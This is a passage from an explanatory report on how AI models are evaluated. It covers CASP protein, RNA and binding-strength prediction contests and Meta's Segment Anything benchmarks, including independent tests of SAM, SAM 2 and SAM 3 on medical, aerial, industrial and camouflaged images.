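A drug also has to bind tightly, and a correct pose does not show how tightly it binds. CASP asked entrants to predict how strongly 140 molecules bind, 123 to the enzyme autotaxin and 17 to the enzyme chymase. Some entrants predicted absolute values and others only a ranking, so the assessors compared rankings.

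They used Kendall's τ, which considers every possible pair of molecules. A pair is concordant if the prediction and the experiment agree on which molecule binds more strongly, and discordant if they disagree. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. The best result in CASP16 was 0.42, which means that 71% of pairs were in the right order and 29% were in the wrong order (71% − 29% = 42%). Random guessing would put about 50% in the right order.

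Measurements of binding strength are imprecise, so even a perfect method could not reach 1. Gilson and colleagues estimated the limit by assuming that a typical measurement is off by a factor of about three. They added random errors of that size to the real data 1,000 times and calculated how well each altered ranking agreed with the original. The average agreement was about 0.73, which means roughly 87% of pairs were in the right order. This ceiling may be slightly too high, because the original data already contained errors that spread the values out, but the best entrant was still far below it.

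In a second stage, the organisers gave entrants the experimental structures of the complexes and asked them to predict the strengths again. The predictions did not improve, so poor poses were not the main obstacle. Gilson and colleagues suspect the scoring functions, the formulas that turn a structure into an estimate of strength. The result is also direct evidence that predicting structures well does not automatically answer the questions people want the structures for.

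### More than one shape

Many proteins switch between several shapes, although Anfinsen's account of folding assumed that each sequence has only one working shape. CASP16 included ten targets with two or more distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five of these targets as partial successes. According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, entrants predicted a previously unknown shape with high accuracy in only one case.

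That case was a porin, a barrel-shaped protein that forms a channel through a membrane. When a certain molecule binds, some strands of the barrel bend inwards to touch it, and the models showed this. But the PDB already contained distant relatives in the same bent state, and all five partial successes had partial templates. This makes it hard to tell whether the programs inferred the change of shape or reproduced it from structures they had been given.

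An arenavirus spike protein shows the more common result. Experiments found an open and a closed form, and CASP asked for models of both. Most models of both targets resembled the open form. A model needed a DockQ of 0.49 to be among the top 5% for the open form, but only 0.26 for the closed one.

These predictions are also harder to judge. A model that matches neither experimental structure may be wrong, or it may show a real shape that no experiment has captured yet. The low scores could therefore overstate the failure, though nobody knows by how much.

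Some molecules move through a continuous range of shapes rather than having a few distinct ones. For 2024 the organisers chose a bacterial protein in which a flexible link of six residues joins two domains, and invited entrants to submit up to 1,000 shapes with the share of time the protein spends in each. They compared the submissions with NMR data and with data from X-ray scattering in solution. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both. Those that fitted the X-ray data best did not rank highly on the NMR data, so success on one measurement would have been a poor guide to the other.

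The assessors used the two independent studies to estimate directly how accurate predictions of the water and ions around an RNA molecule could be. All the predictions fell well below that limit, although differences in solution composition and radiation damage may account for part of the gap.

### The 2026 round

CASP17 focused mostly on these weak areas. The organisers gave immune complexes their own category and at first released every protein target without copy numbers. CASP (2026) counted 35 RNA targets and five that combined protein with RNA or DNA.

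Mao and Yang reported that the team behind EnsembleFold, which led the rankings for single proteins, also came first for immune complexes, for protein complexes overall and for predicting the number of copies. Among automatic servers, it led the combined ranking for complexes of proteins and nucleic acids. Meng Xiangfei, who co-leads the team, said that its models had already led to practical progress in areas such as antibody drug screening and research on viral diseases. The rankings do not show whether any of the failures of 2024 have been overcome.

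The evidence that these problems persist is indirect. While planning the round, the organisers still described immune complexes as a major area of failure and said that predicted poses often fell short of experimental accuracy. For RNA, the errors that Miao and Westhof listed in 2026 are largely the same as those in CASP16.

The choice of targets will complicate comparisons between programs as well as between rounds. CASP's call to laboratories said that if AlphaFold 3 can produce a high-quality model of a structure, the structure is probably not hard enough for the contest, but "if it struggles, we want it." To the extent that laboratories followed this rule, AlphaFold 3's scores will understate its usual accuracy, and its rivals will have an advantage. If two programs are equally good but fail on different proteins, the second will appear much better on a set chosen because the first one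 fails. A large lead over AlphaFold 3 in CASP17 would therefore not prove that a new method is better in general.

### Why the results are so uneven

Researchers mainly attribute the lower prediction accuracy on targets other than single proteins to insufficient training data, a lack of evolutionary signal, and a harder physical problem.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a shortage of data is the most likely reason for the failure on RNA. Every other category has fewer known structures than single proteins, and the PDB released only 116 structures of RNA alone in 2024. Predictions of RNA, ligands and alternative shapes are all more successful when the PDB holds a similar structure to use as a template, but this does not show whether the main difficulty is the shortage of data or the physics. Templates would help just as much in either case, because a program that can copy a known structure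 does not have to work out the forces.

The evolutionary explanation has more specific support. Zhang and colleagues found that models of interfaces were better when the alignment contained more varied sequences, and that this mattered more for two different proteins than for two copies of the same one. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* also reports that AlphaFold 2 is less accurate where the evolutionary signal is missing, as in antibody-antigen and host-pathogen complexes. Predictions went moderately well for the two host-pathogen targets in CASP16, perhaps because the viral proteins attach to places on the human ones where other proteins also bind.

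Yet a missing evolutionary signal does not always lead to failure. A newly synthesised drug has no evolutionary history with its protein, but AlphaFold 3 still placed about half of the molecules to within roughly 1 Å. Known structures may have made the difference, since similar drugs tend to sit in the same pocket and an old complex is therefore a good guide to a new one. At least four of the eight antibody targets also had related structures, but these helped little because the binding loops vary so much that a related antibody often attaches somewhere else. If so, a program needs a precedent for the contact itself, and evolutionary signal is one of several ways to get it.

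AlphaFold cannot always use a good precedent. One target in 2024 was a pair of identical toxin molecules from a bacterium. The PDB held a related pair, joined in much the same way, but AlphaFold accepts templates only for single chains, and its models scored close to zero on DockQ. Three groups that used docking, and a fourth that took particular care over templates, scored above 0.5. A change to the software might have prevented this failure, but more data would not have.

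The best evidence about the physics comes from predictions of binding strength. Entrants who received the correct structures still could not rank the molecules well, so the difficulty lies in getting from structure to energy. The contest does not show whether that step is hard in itself or whether there are too few measurements to learn it from. RNA results also hint that data is not the only problem. If it were, one might expect traditional methods, which depend less on training data than deep learning does, to have a clear advantage when there is no template, but they fail then too.

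The explanations would be easier to tell apart if one factor changed while the others stayed the same. This may soon happen for ligands, because the British project OpenBind aims to determine 500,000 structures of proteins with bound molecules within five years. If existing programs improve sharply after training on these structures, a lack of data was the main obstacle. RNA structures remain slow and expensive to determine, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest training programs on their own most confident predictions, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. They acknowledge that this carries obvious risks. For example, a program that is confidently wrong about non-standard base pairs would learn its own mistakes.

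## Developers' own benchmarks: Segment Anything from 2023 to 2026

CASP's organisers are independent of the groups whose predictions they score. The main results for Segment Anything come from its developers at Meta, who chose the test images, ran the rival models and, for later versions, produced many of the reference masks. Such tests can still be informative, but how informative they are depends more on their design, which changed considerably between 2023 and 2026.

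### One click on 23 datasets

Kirillov and colleagues tested the original model on 23 existing datasets, with images including city streets, paintings, plants, cell nuclei, logs and marine debris. In the main test, a program clicked once on each object, at the point inside the reference mask farthest from its edge. From that click, SAM and an earlier interactive model, RITM, each had to produce a mask. RITM was the strongest of the older models the developers tried.

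SAM had a higher average IoU than RITM on 16 of the 23 datasets. The results Kirillov and colleagues published for each dataset range from a 47-point lead for SAM, on plants, to a 21-point lead for RITM, on scenes filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The median difference was 6 points in SAM's favour, and the mean was 9, largely because SAM led by more than 40 points on plants, cell nuclei and boulders.

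The scores themselves were low, mainly because one click often doesn't show which object is meant. In a separate test on photographs of people, SAM's average IoU was about 55% after one click and 90% after three. After one click, SAM probably often outlined a piece of clothing or a body part instead of the whole person.

Most datasets record only one correct mask for each object, so the developers also asked annotators to rate masks from 1 (nonsense) to 10 (pixel-perfect). SAM's average ratings were between 7 and 9, which in the guidelines means an identifiable object with small, rare errors. Annotators consistently rated SAM above RITM, even on the paintings, where RITM had the higher IoU. But the ratings are a more lenient test, because a neat mask of a shirt can earn a high rating even if the dataset's reference mask covers the whole person.

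SAM's advantage shrank as the number of clicks rose from one to nine, and Kirillov and colleagues expected specialised interactive tools to outperform it when the user gives many clicks. They also acknowledged that SAM can miss fine structures, add small stray patches and draw less crisp boundaries than slower methods that zoom in. They expected tools made for a particular field to do better than SAM in that field, a more modest position than Meta AI took in its announcement.

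### The best of three masks

The results above use the mask with SAM's highest confidence score. The developers also report an "oracle" score, which uses whichever of SAM's three masks best matches the reference. On this measure SAM beat RITM on all 23 datasets.

The oracle is a fair way to score ambiguous clicks. Suppose someone clicks on a shirt and SAM returns masks of a sleeve, the shirt and the whole person, with the highest confidence score for the shirt. If the reference mask covers the person, the shirt mask might score only 0.40, although it is a legitimate answer to the click. The oracle would pick the mask of the person, which might score 0.90. A user who sees all three masks could make the same choice.

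An automatic system cannot pick the best of the three masks, because it has no reference mask to compare them with, so it has to use the one SAM ranks highest. Keeping the best of three also raises the score when the click is unambiguous. If the three masks for a coin score 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90, and SAM ranks the 0.87 mask highest, the oracle adds three points that have nothing to do with ambiguity. RITM produces only one mask, so it cannot gain in this way. The oracle result therefore shows that SAM's three masks usually included a good one. The 16 wins out of 23 are a better guide to how SAM performs unattended.

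### Edges and instances

Kirillov and colleagues also tested SAM on tasks for which they had not trained it, including marking the edges in photographs from BSDS500, a benchmark on which 1 is a perfect score. SAM scored 0.768, compared with 0.600 for a classic method from 1986, 0.788 for a neural network trained for the task in 2015, and 0.840 for one from 2022. SAM marked more edges than the human annotators had, and even the sensible extra ones counted as errors.

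To test SAM on instance segmentation, the developers used a detector called ViTDet to draw boxes around objects, and SAM produced a mask for each box. They compared these masks with ViTDet's own on two standard datasets, COCO and LVIS, using average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the right objects with well-fitting masks. SAM scored 46.5 on COCO, against ViTDet's 51.0, and 44.7 on LVIS, against 46.6. But annotators rated SAM's masks higher than ViTDet's.

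The developers' explanation is that ViTDet learned the annotators' habits by training on these datasets. Masks in LVIS, for example, never contain holes, so a model that correctly leaves out the hole in a doughnut would score lower than one that fills it in. The explanation is plausible and also applies to later versions of Segment Anything, which trained on data labelled in much the same way as Meta's own tests.

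### A model that helps to label its training data

Large collections of masks did not exist, so Meta built what it calls a data engine, in which the model helps produce the data used to train its next version. According to Kirillov and colleagues, annotators first outlined objects with a browser tool that ran SAM. The developers retrained SAM on the new masks six times, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. Then SAM masked the objects it detected with high confidence, and annotators added the ones it had missed.

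In the last stage, SAM generated masks without human help. Software prompted it with a grid of 1,024 points on each image, kept the stable masks with high confidence scores, and removed duplicates. This produced SA-1B, a dataset of 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. A model trained only on the automatic masks scored about half a point lower than one that also used the human-assisted masks.

To check the quality of SA-1B, professional annotators corrected about 50,000 masks in 500 images. For 94% of the masks, the IoU between the original and corrected versions was above 90%. The developers compare this with 85–91% agreement between two annotators in earlier studies, but the comparison favours SAM. The annotators started from SAM's masks and used SAM to correct them, so they left acceptable outlines unchanged. Two people who each start from a blank image will draw different outlines even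 when both are right. The check is good evidence that few masks had errors worth fixing, but weaker evidence that they were as accurate as masks a person would draw independently.

The data engine did not affect the reference masks in the 23 datasets, because those datasets already existed. Training and testing were more closely linked for SAM 2, because Ravi and colleagues built a video dataset, SA-V, for both. *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024) describes the last phase of SA-V's data engine, in which SAM 2 proposed the masks and annotators made only minor adjustments, at 4.5 seconds per frame.

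When an annotator accepts a model's proposed mask with minor changes, the mask keeps the model's tendencies, such as where it places a blurred edge. If a test uses these masks as its reference, a model with the same tendencies has an advantage over an equally accurate model without them. The advantage could be large for thin objects, because small shifts change their IoU a lot.

### SAM 3 and the SA-Co benchmark

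Meta released SAM 3 in November 2025. To test how it responds to concept prompts, Carion and colleagues built a benchmark called SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts). Its most carefully labelled part, SA-Co/Gold, pairs about 15,800 images with 51,800 different phrases taken from automatic captions and a catalogue of concepts based on Wikidata.

For phrases that might apply to the image, SA-Co/Gold has the three independent annotations described earlier, and a model's score comes from the one closest to its answer. The annotators did not see SAM 3's answers, though their drawing tool used the original SAM.

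In 84% of the image-phrase pairs, nothing in the image matches the phrase, so the correct output is no mask. Many of these are "hard negatives", phrases chosen because they are nearly right. For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, the software might propose "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua". It keeps the phrase if an earlier version of SAM 3 masked the cat anyway. These phrases test whether a model uses the meaning of the phrase or just outlines the most prominent object. They also put SAM 3 at some disadvantage, since they were selected for causing errors in an earlier version of it.

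Meta has published two figures for the number of concepts in the whole benchmark, 207,000 unique phrases in the paper and 270,000 in Carion and colleagues' code repository. The paper's counts for the separate parts add up to about 217,000. The total cannot be higher than that, and it may be lower because some phrases may appear in more than one part. The repository's figure is probably 207,000 with two digits swapped.

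Only 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold were absent from the human-checked, external and video data used to train SAM 3. The true share of new phrases may be even lower, because this count excludes a synthetic training set with 38 million phrases. The benchmark therefore mainly tests SAM 3 on phrases that were in its training data, and provides less evidence about how it handles new concepts.

### How the cgF1 score works

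The main score, classification-gated F1 (cgF1), combines how well a model decides whether the concept is in the image with how well it masks all of the concept's instances. It ignores predictions with confidence below 0.5, because people using the model also need a fixed cutoff.

The masking part, pmF1, uses only images that contain the concept. Software pairs predicted masks with reference masks and counts a pair as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold. With TP correct masks, FP predicted masks that match nothing and FN missed objects,

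F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The software pools the counts over all the images, repeats the calculation at ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, and averages the results.

The recognition part ignores the quality of the masks and asks only whether the model predicted any. It uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. Here TP, FP, TN and FN count images instead of masks, and TN is the number of images where the model correctly predicted nothing:

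MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

Suppose that 156 of 1,000 images contain the requested concept. A model detects it in 140 of them and wrongly reports it in 40 of the other 844. It classifies 94.4% of the images correctly, but its MCC is only 0.80, because more than a fifth of its detections are wrong.

The final score multiplies the two parts:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC.

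On SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3 had a pmF1 of 0.661 and an MCC of 0.82. Multiplying these together and then by 100 gives 54.2. The reported score is 54.1 because the developers average the scores of seven domains and round the two measures. People had a pmF1 of 0.770 and an MCC of 0.94, with a reported score of 72.8. SAM 3 scored below people by about the same proportion on both measures.

### How close SAM 3 comes to people

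SAM 3's 54.1 is 74% of the human score, but the percentage varies widely between the seven domains.

| Part of SA-Co/Gold | People | SAM 3 | SAM 3 as a share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded scenes | 70.4 | 61.1 | 87% |
| Stock photographs | 64.3 | 53.7 | 84% |
| Sports equipment | 80.4 | 65.5 | 81% |
| Web images with phrases from captions | 64.1 | 47.3 | 74% |
| Attributes, such as "pink rose" | 80.2 | 54.9 | 68% |
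| Food and drink | 78.3 | 53.4 | 68% |
| Common concepts, such as "bunk bed" | 71.6 | 42.5 | 59% |

SAM 3 comes closest to human performance in crowded scenes and does worst on concepts that most people would recognise. This is partly because it recognises those concepts less reliably than people do, with an MCC of 0.70 against 0.89.

The repository describes the result as "75-80% of human performance" but does not list the scores it combines. For boxes instead of masks, SAM 3 reaches 75% of the human level on SA-Co/Gold. On video, it reaches 82–89% on a tracking score called pHOTA, but only 57–71% on cgF1. The 75–80% range is therefore a rough summary, and slightly high for image masks.

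The software company Ultralytics gives a higher figure in its guide to SAM 3, 88% of an "estimated lower bound" on human performance. A lower bound is a cautious estimate of how well people do, so dividing by it makes the model look better than dividing by the upper bound used in the current paper. But the guide also gives SAM 3 a cgF1 of 65.0, which at 88% implies a human score of about 74, close to the current paper's 72.8. Most of the drop from 88% to 74% therefore comes from SAM 3's own score, which fell from 65.0 to 54.1.

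The fall probably comes from a change in the formula rather than a worse model. The guide describes pmF1 as an average over images, while the current version pools all the objects. If a model finds the only dog in one image and 20 of the 50 birds in another, with no false alarms, its F1 scores are 1.00 and 0.57, which average 0.79. When the objects are pooled, it has found 21 of 51, and its score is 0.58. In a test of one component of SAM 3, the guide and the paper give the same MCC, 0.82, but pmF1 falls from 77.1 in the guide to 63.4 in the paper.

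The human score of 72.8 is high partly because of how it is calculated. For each phrase, Carion and colleagues choose the two of three annotators whose masks agree best, then treat one person's masks as the prediction and the other's as the reference. On the phrases with three annotations, this method gives 76.2, while pairs chosen at random give 55.5. The random-pair score isn't directly comparable with SAM 3's 54.1, because SAM 3 has three chances to match an annotator and a random pair has only one.

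Comparing the best human score with SAM 3's best score is fairer, though still not quite equal. If one annotator misreads a phrase and the other two agree, the human score is based on the two who agree, so the mistake is dropped, while SAM 3's mistakes always count. A more even test would pick one annotator in advance and score that person and SAM 3 against the other two. Meta has released the benchmark, so outside researchers could run this test.

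### How much of the lead depends on the benchmark

On SA-Co/Gold, SAM 3 scores more than twice as high as the best rival, OWLv2, which scores 24.6, and Meta says that SAM 3 "doubles the accuracy of existing systems". On other groups' benchmarks its lead is usually smaller. For masks on LVIS, SAM 3 has an AP of 48.5, and the best previous result without training on that dataset was 38.5. For boxes on COCO, SAM 3 scores 56.4 and DINO-X scores 56.0. On RF100-VL, a collection of specialised datasets, SAM 3 scores 15.2 without further training, slightly below the 15.7 of the older Grounding DINO. After training on a few labelled examples from each dataset, SAM 3 scores 36.5. At least for prompts that use specialised terms, this counts against Meta AI's 2023 prediction that practitioners would seldom need to fine-tune.

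These comparisons do not disprove the doubling, because COCO has only 80 categories, too few to test a model built for a huge vocabulary. But most of SAM 3's lead over DINO-X comes from recognition, where SAM 3 has an MCC of 0.82 and DINO-X has 0.38. The difference in pmF1 is fairly modest, at 66.1 to 55.2. SAM 3 is much better at detecting when a concept is absent, and its developers had trained it on large numbers of hard negatives like those in the test.

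The developers also trained smaller versions of SAM 3 on different mixtures of data. Trained only on external datasets, the model scored 23.7, about the same as the best rival. Adding Meta's high-quality data, which came from the same sources and labelling process as the benchmark, raised the score to 45.5. The gain might mean the model learned the annotators' conventions, but the new data were also more plentiful and more varied, which would help on any test.

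Results on food and drink help a little to separate these explanations. Synthetic data that did not target this domain raised the score there from 20.5 to 30.1, so some of the benefit carries over to unfamiliar material. The high-quality data, which did include the domain, raised it to 53.3. But those data were also better because humans had corrected them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similarity to the test.

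Parts of the benchmark outside SA-Co/Gold depend even more on earlier models. For some existing datasets that had only boxes, Meta gave the boxes to SAM 2 and used the masks it produced as the reference. A model that drew a better outline than SAM 2 would lose points there.

### A broader task with each release

In 2023, SAM's ability to respond to text was a proof of concept. Kirillov and colleagues showed a few examples, such as a "beaver tooth grille" on a car, but gave no overall score. Two years later, text prompts were the main task for SAM 3, and Meta's earlier models segmented well enough to make labeling data for that task practical. Annotators used SAM to draw masks for the SA-Co benchmark, and SAM 2 supplied many of the first proposals for SAM 3's training data.

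Progress on the old task of segmenting objects from clicks has slowed. On a suite of 37 datasets, the average IoU after one click was 58.5% for SAM, 66.4% for an updated SAM 2 and 66.1% for SAM 3. After five clicks, the figures were 82.1%, 84.3% and 85.1%. The small gains after five clicks could mean that the models are near the limit set by the reference masks, but the developers do not report how closely two people's masks match on this suite.

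SAM 3.1, released on 27 March 2026, is the latest update listed in Carion and colleagues' repository, and it makes the model faster without changing the task. SAM 3 tracks every object in a video separately, while SAM 3.1 processes them in groups, which Meta says is about seven times as fast with 128 objects. Accuracy hardly changed. On the three video parts of SA-Co, cgF1 went from 30.3 to 30.5, from 50.8 to 52.9 and from 36.4 to 36.3. People scored 53.1, 71.2 and 58.5 on the same parts. On DAVIS17, an older video benchmark in which the model receives the object's mask at the start, SAM 3.1 scores 92.7 out of 100. Results on following a given object are therefore a poor guide to how well a model finds every matching object itself.

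The family has also expanded beyond masks. *Open 3D Generation Pipeline* describes SAM 3D Body, a companion model that turns a picture of a person into a three-dimensional figure.

### Why Meta built its own test, and what a blind one would add

Carion and colleagues had good reasons to design a new benchmark. LVIS has about 1,200 categories, while SAM 3 is supposed to accept any simple noun phrase that describes something visible. The usual score, AP, is an average over categories. With tens of thousands of phrases, most appear only once in the test, so the average depends largely on chance. AP also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is useful for deciding which masks to keep.

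SA-Co is stronger than CASP in some respects. SA-Co/Gold has about 169,000 image-phrase pairs, whereas CASP16 had 54 units for single proteins, so chance affects SA-Co/Gold's overall score much less. The repeated annotations also give a direct estimate of how far people agree, which CASP lacked for single proteins.

But SA-Co does not separate entrants from judges. The same team chose the phrases, wrote the annotators' instructions, trained the model, designed the score and ran the rival systems. The team made some effort to be fair, such as giving two rivals many phrases at once because this improved their results. However, it used LVIS to set several rivals' confidence cutoffs, and a cutoff that works there may produce too many false alarms on a test full of hard negatives. In CASP, each group chooses its own settings.

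The developers could also revise the scoring after seeing results. The change to pmF1 lowered SAM 3's score by 11 points, which does not suggest that they were trying to inflate it. But it also lowered the best rival's score, from 34.3 to 24.6, and SAM 3's lead grew from 1.9 to 2.2 times the rival's score. CASP's assessors also adjust their methods between rounds, but they do not compete in the category they judge.

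A blind test would be easier to arrange for images than for proteins, because outsiders can take new photographs at any time and keep the labels private. They would still have to set labeling rules, such as whether a mirror includes its frame, and give them to every entrant in advance.

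## Independent tests of segmentation on difficult and unfamiliar images

Most researchers outside Meta who have tested Segment Anything wanted to use it on a particular kind of image, such as a body scan, an aerial photograph or an X-ray of a battery. They usually test it on existing datasets whose reference masks did not come from Meta, which avoids the close link between training and test data in SA-Co. But many of their papers introduce an adapted version of the model, and a low score for the original makes the adaptation look better.

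The prompt matters as much as the image, because a box around a tumour shows the model where the tumour is, but if the prompt is just the word "tumour", the model has to find it.

### Medical scans and microscope slides

In *Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran one of the broadest tests of the first two versions, using 33 datasets of photographs, videos, medical scans and industrial images. They prompted the models with boxes and clicks, and also tried an automatic mode in which the model segments everything it can. They used the reference mask to decide which automatic segments to keep, so even those scores relied partly on the correct answer.

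Medical researchers usually report the Dice score, which is twice the area the two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas. For a single mask it equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so an IoU of 0.80 corresponds to a Dice score of 0.89.

| Target (Dice score) | Best specialised model | SAM, automatic | SAM, box | SAM 2, automatic | SAM 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps, five datasets | 0.749 | 0.486 | 0.913 | 0.109 | 0.927 |
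| Breast lesions in ultrasound | 0.545 | 0.477 | 0.849 | 0.156 | 0.895 |
| Skin lesions | 0.863 | 0.350 | 0.843 | 0.182 | 0.824 |
| COVID-19 infection in lung scans | 0.432 | 0.431 | 0.858 | 0.244 | 0.893 |

When given a box, SAM and SAM 2 beat the specialised models on three of the four targets. But the specialised models had to find the lesion themselves, so this does not make SAM the better tool for a doctor who has not yet found it. Without a box, both SAM and SAM 2 did worse than the specialised models, and SAM 2 did much worse than SAM. Other early studies had similar results. *XAI-CLIP* (2026) summarises one by He and colleagues in which SAM underperformed on 12 public medical datasets. The current version of *A Survey on Segment Anything Model (SAM)* (Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 192 papers about SAM and SAM 2, also reports that both are weaker without explicit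 prompts.

SAM 3 accepts words as prompts, so in principle it no longer needs the box. *Medical SAM3* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 medical datasets, using one standard medical term per target and no boxes or clicks. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of SAM 3 on medical images and compared it with the original. On ten datasets related to their training data, the original had an average Dice score of 54.0%. On seven others it averaged 11.9%, and on two collections of colon polyp images it scored 0.0%.

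Those two collections are among the five on which SAM 2 averaged 0.927 when given a box. SAM 2 could therefore outline a polyp once somebody had boxed it, while SAM 3 could not find one from a word. SAM 3 still seems able to outline objects, however. *MedSAM3* (2025) also found it inconsistent on medical images with text alone, but when the researchers added a box, its scores approached or passed those of conventional models trained for the task. *Adapting Segment Anything Model 3 for Concept-Driven Lesion Segmentation in Medical Images* (2026) describes a comparison on three-dimensional scans in which SAM 3 beat SAM 2 on most tasks using only visual prompts.

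There is less evidence on microscopy, one of the examples Meta AI gave in 2023. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of SAM 3, the closest images are stained tissue slides. SAM 3 scored 68.9% on glands, which have fairly distinct shapes, and 16.3% on breast cancer tissue. Neither result shows how well it separates individual cells.

### Aerial, street and industrial images

For scenes with many kinds of object, researchers often use mean IoU. They calculate the IoU for each category across all the test images, then average over the categories. To score well, a model has to label each region with the right category.

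In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave SAM 3 the category names from three such datasets without changing the model. It scored 37.5 out of 100 on ADE20K (everyday indoor and outdoor scenes), 66.9 on Cityscapes (city streets) and 27.6 on iSAID (aerial photographs). The best models trained on masks from each dataset scored 61.2, 85.4 and 69.7, respectively.

SAM 3's aerial score is poor by that standard but good for a model without aerial training. Five other systems that accept text prompts, all trained on ordinary photographs, scored between 3.6 and 8.1 on the same images. OpenWorldSAM, which combines SAM 2 with a language model, scored 3.6, rising to only 22.3 after training on a separate aerial dataset with masks. SAM 3 is therefore a large improvement on unfamiliar aerial images, but it is still far from good enough to replace a model trained on them.

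SAM and SAM 2 performed poorly on some industrial images even when given boxes. Zhao and colleagues used X-rays of batteries, in which the task is to locate the ends of thin stacked plates. The plates lack clear outlines and barely stand out from the background. On the regular images, a specialised model scored 0.954 for counting the plates correctly, while SAM with boxes scored 0.147 and SAM 2 scored 0.128.

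Results for surface defects were mixed. Researchers often score defect detection by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a defective item above a sound one. Guessing scores 50%. On MVTec, a standard collection of factory images, the best specialised model scored 99.2%, SAM with boxes 77.8% and SAM 2 with boxes 72.7%. On VisA, a second collection, SAM 2 with boxes scored 98.7% and the best specialised model 96.0%. But a box around a defect already reveals that the item is defective, which is most of what a factory inspection is meant to find out. These tests predate SAM 3, so they don't show how it would do on the same images.

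### When the boundary depends on context

Zhao and colleagues call things like cars context-independent concepts, because a model can recognise them from their own features, whether on a road or in a showroom. A context-dependent concept, such as a camouflaged animal, a lesion or a product defect, exists only in relation to its surroundings. A moth is camouflaged on bark but not on a white wall, and a dark patch may be a lesion in one part of a scan and healthy tissue in another.

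The boundary can also depend on context. A model that relies on changes in colour or texture may detect none where a moth's wing meets the bark, but many inside the wing. A person draws the outline by recognising the moth and inferring where the rest of the wing must be. A pane of glass shows whatever is behind it, so its own appearance gives little evidence of where it ends.

Zhao and colleagues tested the models on COD10K, a collection of images of camouflaged animals and objects, using the S-measure, which scores how well the structure of two masks agrees. Perfect agreement scores 1, but an empty mask can score about 0.5. The best specialised model scored 0.898. SAM scored 0.786 in automatic mode and 0.882 when given a box around the object, while SAM 2 scored 0.587 in automatic mode and 0.911 with a box. On transparent objects, both SAM and SAM 2 outscored the specialised models when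 given boxes.

SAM and SAM 2 still performed poorly on shadows when given boxes. Researchers measure shadow detection with the balanced error rate, the average of the share of shadow pixels missed and the share of other pixels wrongly marked as shadow. On the ISTD dataset, SAM with a box had an error rate of 15.0%, SAM 2 had 18.0%, and the best specialist model had 1.1%. A box around a shadow usually includes the object that casts it, and both models tend to segment objects rather than shadows.

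Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, tested SAM 3 on many of the same datasets with short phrases instead of boxes. Given "shadow", it had an error rate of 10.3% on ISTD, lower than either earlier model's with a box. Given "camouflaged object", it detected something in only 2% of the COD10K images, and its masks had an average IoU of 0.010.

This failure came mostly from the component that estimates how likely the concept is to be in the image and multiplies every candidate's score by that estimate. SAM 3 keeps only candidates that score at least 0.5, so if the estimate is 0.1, even a candidate with a perfect score is discarded. When Wu and colleagues fixed the estimate at 1 and changed nothing else, the IoU on COD10K rose from 0.010 to 0.469. The model had therefore been locating many of the hidden animals and then discarding those candidates.

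The wording of the prompt can cause the same problem. SAM 3 detected something in 93% of images of transparent objects when the prompt was "glass", but in only 1% when it was "see-through object". Before filtering, its maps for the two phrases were almost equally good, with IoUs of 0.878 and 0.840. On COD10K, it detected something in 67% of images when the prompt was the animal's name and in 6% when it was "camouflaged animal". This makes the zero on polyps harder to interpret, since Jiang and colleagues tried only one term for each target. But better wording is not always available, because someone searching for a hidden animal may not know its species.

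Fixing the estimate at 1 does not solve the problem, because the component also prevents false alarms. Across the study's seven tasks, the unmodified model responded to 35.9% of the concepts that were present and correctly returned nothing for 99.6% of those that were absent. With the estimate fixed at 1, the figures were 90.5% and 22.4%. Wu and colleagues also cite a study called CAFE, in which SAM 3 often accepted misleading prompts on edited images, so the model can wrongly accept prompts as well as wrongly reject them. SAM 3.1, the latest update, accepted and rejected prompts at almost the same rates as SAM 3.

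### Thin, branching and faint objects

Thin structures remain difficult even when the model produces a mask. Jiang and colleagues tested SAM 3 on fine, branching blood vessels in four collections of retinal photographs. Its Dice scores ranged from 17.9% to 34.1%, and its masks contained widespread false positives. The fine-tuned version scored between 54.4% and 63.1%. Part of the remaining gap comes from the Dice measure, which penalizes errors on thin objects heavily.

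Scores were also low for faint targets. On ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, where the nodule often blends into the tissue around it, SAM 3 scored 4.2% and the fine-tuned version scored 40.8%.

Edge detection can help show whether such failures come from the model or from what it was asked to do. The first SAM's score of 0.768 on the BSDS500 edge benchmark came from prompting it across the whole image and tracing the borders of its masks. With the prompt "edges", SAM 3 scored 0.035 on the same benchmark, and 0.340 with the presence estimate fixed at 1. SAM 3 had learned to produce masks of separate objects, and an edge is not an object, so these lower scores don't show that it had become worse at finding where objects end.

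### Noise, blur and weather

Researchers test robustness by degrading images in controlled ways while keeping the reference masks the same. *COD10K-C* (2026) did this for specialised camouflage models. Most of the models kept about 97% of their Dice score under fog, which fades an image without changing its structure. Noise and blur lowered scores more because they destroy the fine texture that separates a hidden animal from its background. The score of one leading model, SINet-v2, fell from 0.734 to 0.632 in rain and to 0.566 with heavy random noise. Another model lost about a quarter of its score under motion blur.

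The nearest evidence for SAM 3 comes from *ActiveSAM* (2026), a method that speeds up an unmodified SAM 3 by dropping categories that are probably absent from the image. The paper compares two systems built on SAM 3 with two built on CLIP, an older model that matches images to text. The test images had four kinds of damage, including noise and motion blur, at the highest standard severity. The SAM 3 systems stayed far ahead under every kind of damage, and the CLIP systems fell below a mean IoU of 20 with random noise. This is good evidence that SAM 3 handles damaged images better than earlier models, but it doesn't show that its scores on them are good enough to rely on, and all the datasets were of ordinary scenes.

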